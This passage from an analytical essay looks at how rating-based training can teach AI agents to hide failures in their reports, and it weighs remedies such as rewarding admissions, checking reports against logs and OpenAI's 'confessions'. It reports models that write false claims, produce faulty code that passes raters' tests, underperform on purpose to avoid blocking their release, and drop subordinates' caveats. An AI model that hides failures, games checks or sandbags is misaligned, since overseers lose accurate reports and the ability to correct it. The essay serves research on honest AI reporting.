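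Whether developers will use that freedom is less certain. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and a company competing for those users has a reason to keep its reports pleasant. Developers may then face the kind of pressure that managers face from their careers, and pass it on to the model through the ratings. This seems to me the best reason to expect motivational loss to return, and it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

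It is also unclear how far these results apply to reports between agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collected 84 papers and systems and found only two that attached training signals to individual messages. The most common approach, in 23 entries, was to attach signals to a whole agent. Such a signal rates a subordinate agent's report together with the rest of its work, so the effect on candour depends on what the judge looks at. If the judge checks the work against the facts, candour inside the team should be rewarded, as it was for Tessler and colleagues' players, whose bonus depended on their successors. If the judge only looks at the final report, every agent's messages may drift towards whatever makes that report look good. Zhang notes that public material on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's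 Claude Code, doesn't disclose whether their developers train coordination.

### Rewarding admissions and checking reports

The simplest remedy is to approve more admitted failures. In the example, raising their approval rate from 20% to 60% cuts the share of reports that must be checked from 78% to 33%. But it also weakens the incentive to keep trying. Suppose an agent could make one more attempt with a 20% chance of real success and admit the failure if it didn't work. The attempt raises its expected approval by 14 percentage points when 20% of admissions are approved, but by only 6 points when 60% are, so any penalty for time or computing power is more likely to make giving up the better choice. The reward for admitting a failure must also stay below the reward for a success, or the agent would gain by reporting failures that hadn't happened.

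Developers can also punish detected concealment more severely. If it scored −1 instead of zero, checking about 37% of reports would be enough to make concealment score no better than admission on average, even if admissions were still approved only 20% of the time.

The program that Yang and colleagues built to compare reports with logs found 87% of the false claims. At that rate, and with no extra penalty, the developer would have to check 89% of reports, instead of the 78% that would be enough if checks caught every false claim. Without a description of the false claims to look for, the same underlying model found only 60%. At that rate, even checking every report wouldn't be enough, because a concealed failure would still earn approval 36% of the time, compared with 20% for an admitted one.

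The detection rate may also fall as training continues. If half of the concealments are of a kind the checker always catches and half are of a kind it never catches, training against that checker removes the first kind and makes the second more common. Wen and colleagues' raters could run the programs, but the trained model's faulty programs still passed the tests the raters wrote. Developers should therefore use one check for training and a different one to find out whether the training worked.

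Inspecting the model's internal states might provide such a separate check. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly detected deception deliberately built into another model, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through training.

Waiting before rating a report would help even without a special checker. A manager who rates a summary a month later may have learned by then that the project failed. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later ratings could reduce the reward for pleasant errors, but only for errors the manager discovers and traces back to the report.

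### Confessions

OpenAI has also tested rewarding honesty separately. After giving its main answer, the model is told to write a confession stating what it was supposed to do, whether it did so, and what it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the main answer's rating.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and keep the reward for its misbehaviour. They use a hard programming task to explain why honest confessions should earn more reward than lies. If an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that cheated can easily prove it,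 so an honest confession should convince the judge more often.

The experiment with the weak judge supports this. While the model was learning to write false word counts in its letters, the same judge was scoring its confessions, which became more accurate. By the end, the confessions included nearly every failure to follow the instructions.

OpenAI also trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. If the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, and if it did so in a tenth of them, 44%. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, but describes the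 work as a proof of concept, and all the evidence comes from the developer.

Most of the unconfessed violations came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is what one would expect from a remedy for motivational loss. A confession can recover what the agent knew and left out, but not the rule that Liu's agents never worked out or a file that a subordinate skipped without telling anyone.

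A confession may also leave out things nobody asked about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, the instructions said that a high score would prevent the model's release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers without mentioning this reason. In many other tests, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning did better than one that read its confession, so the two are more useful together.

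Confessions don't make the main answer more honest, because the model keeps its reward for that answer even if it confesses, so a director who reads only the report is as badly informed as before. In a chain of agents, a senior agent might also leave out its subordinates' confessions when it summarizes their reports, as RI-Bench's committee chairs left out the limits on witnesses' claims. A company would do better to send confessions to someone outside the chain, such as an auditor, who would need time to read them.

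The method also requires the developer not to use confessions to lower the ratings of main answers. If it did, the model would again lose approval by admitting failures, and training would favour confessions that left them out. A developer can keep the two ratings separate more reliably than an employer can keep a promise of amnesty, because software applies the ratings. An employer may still remember an admission when deciding promotions, and employees know it.
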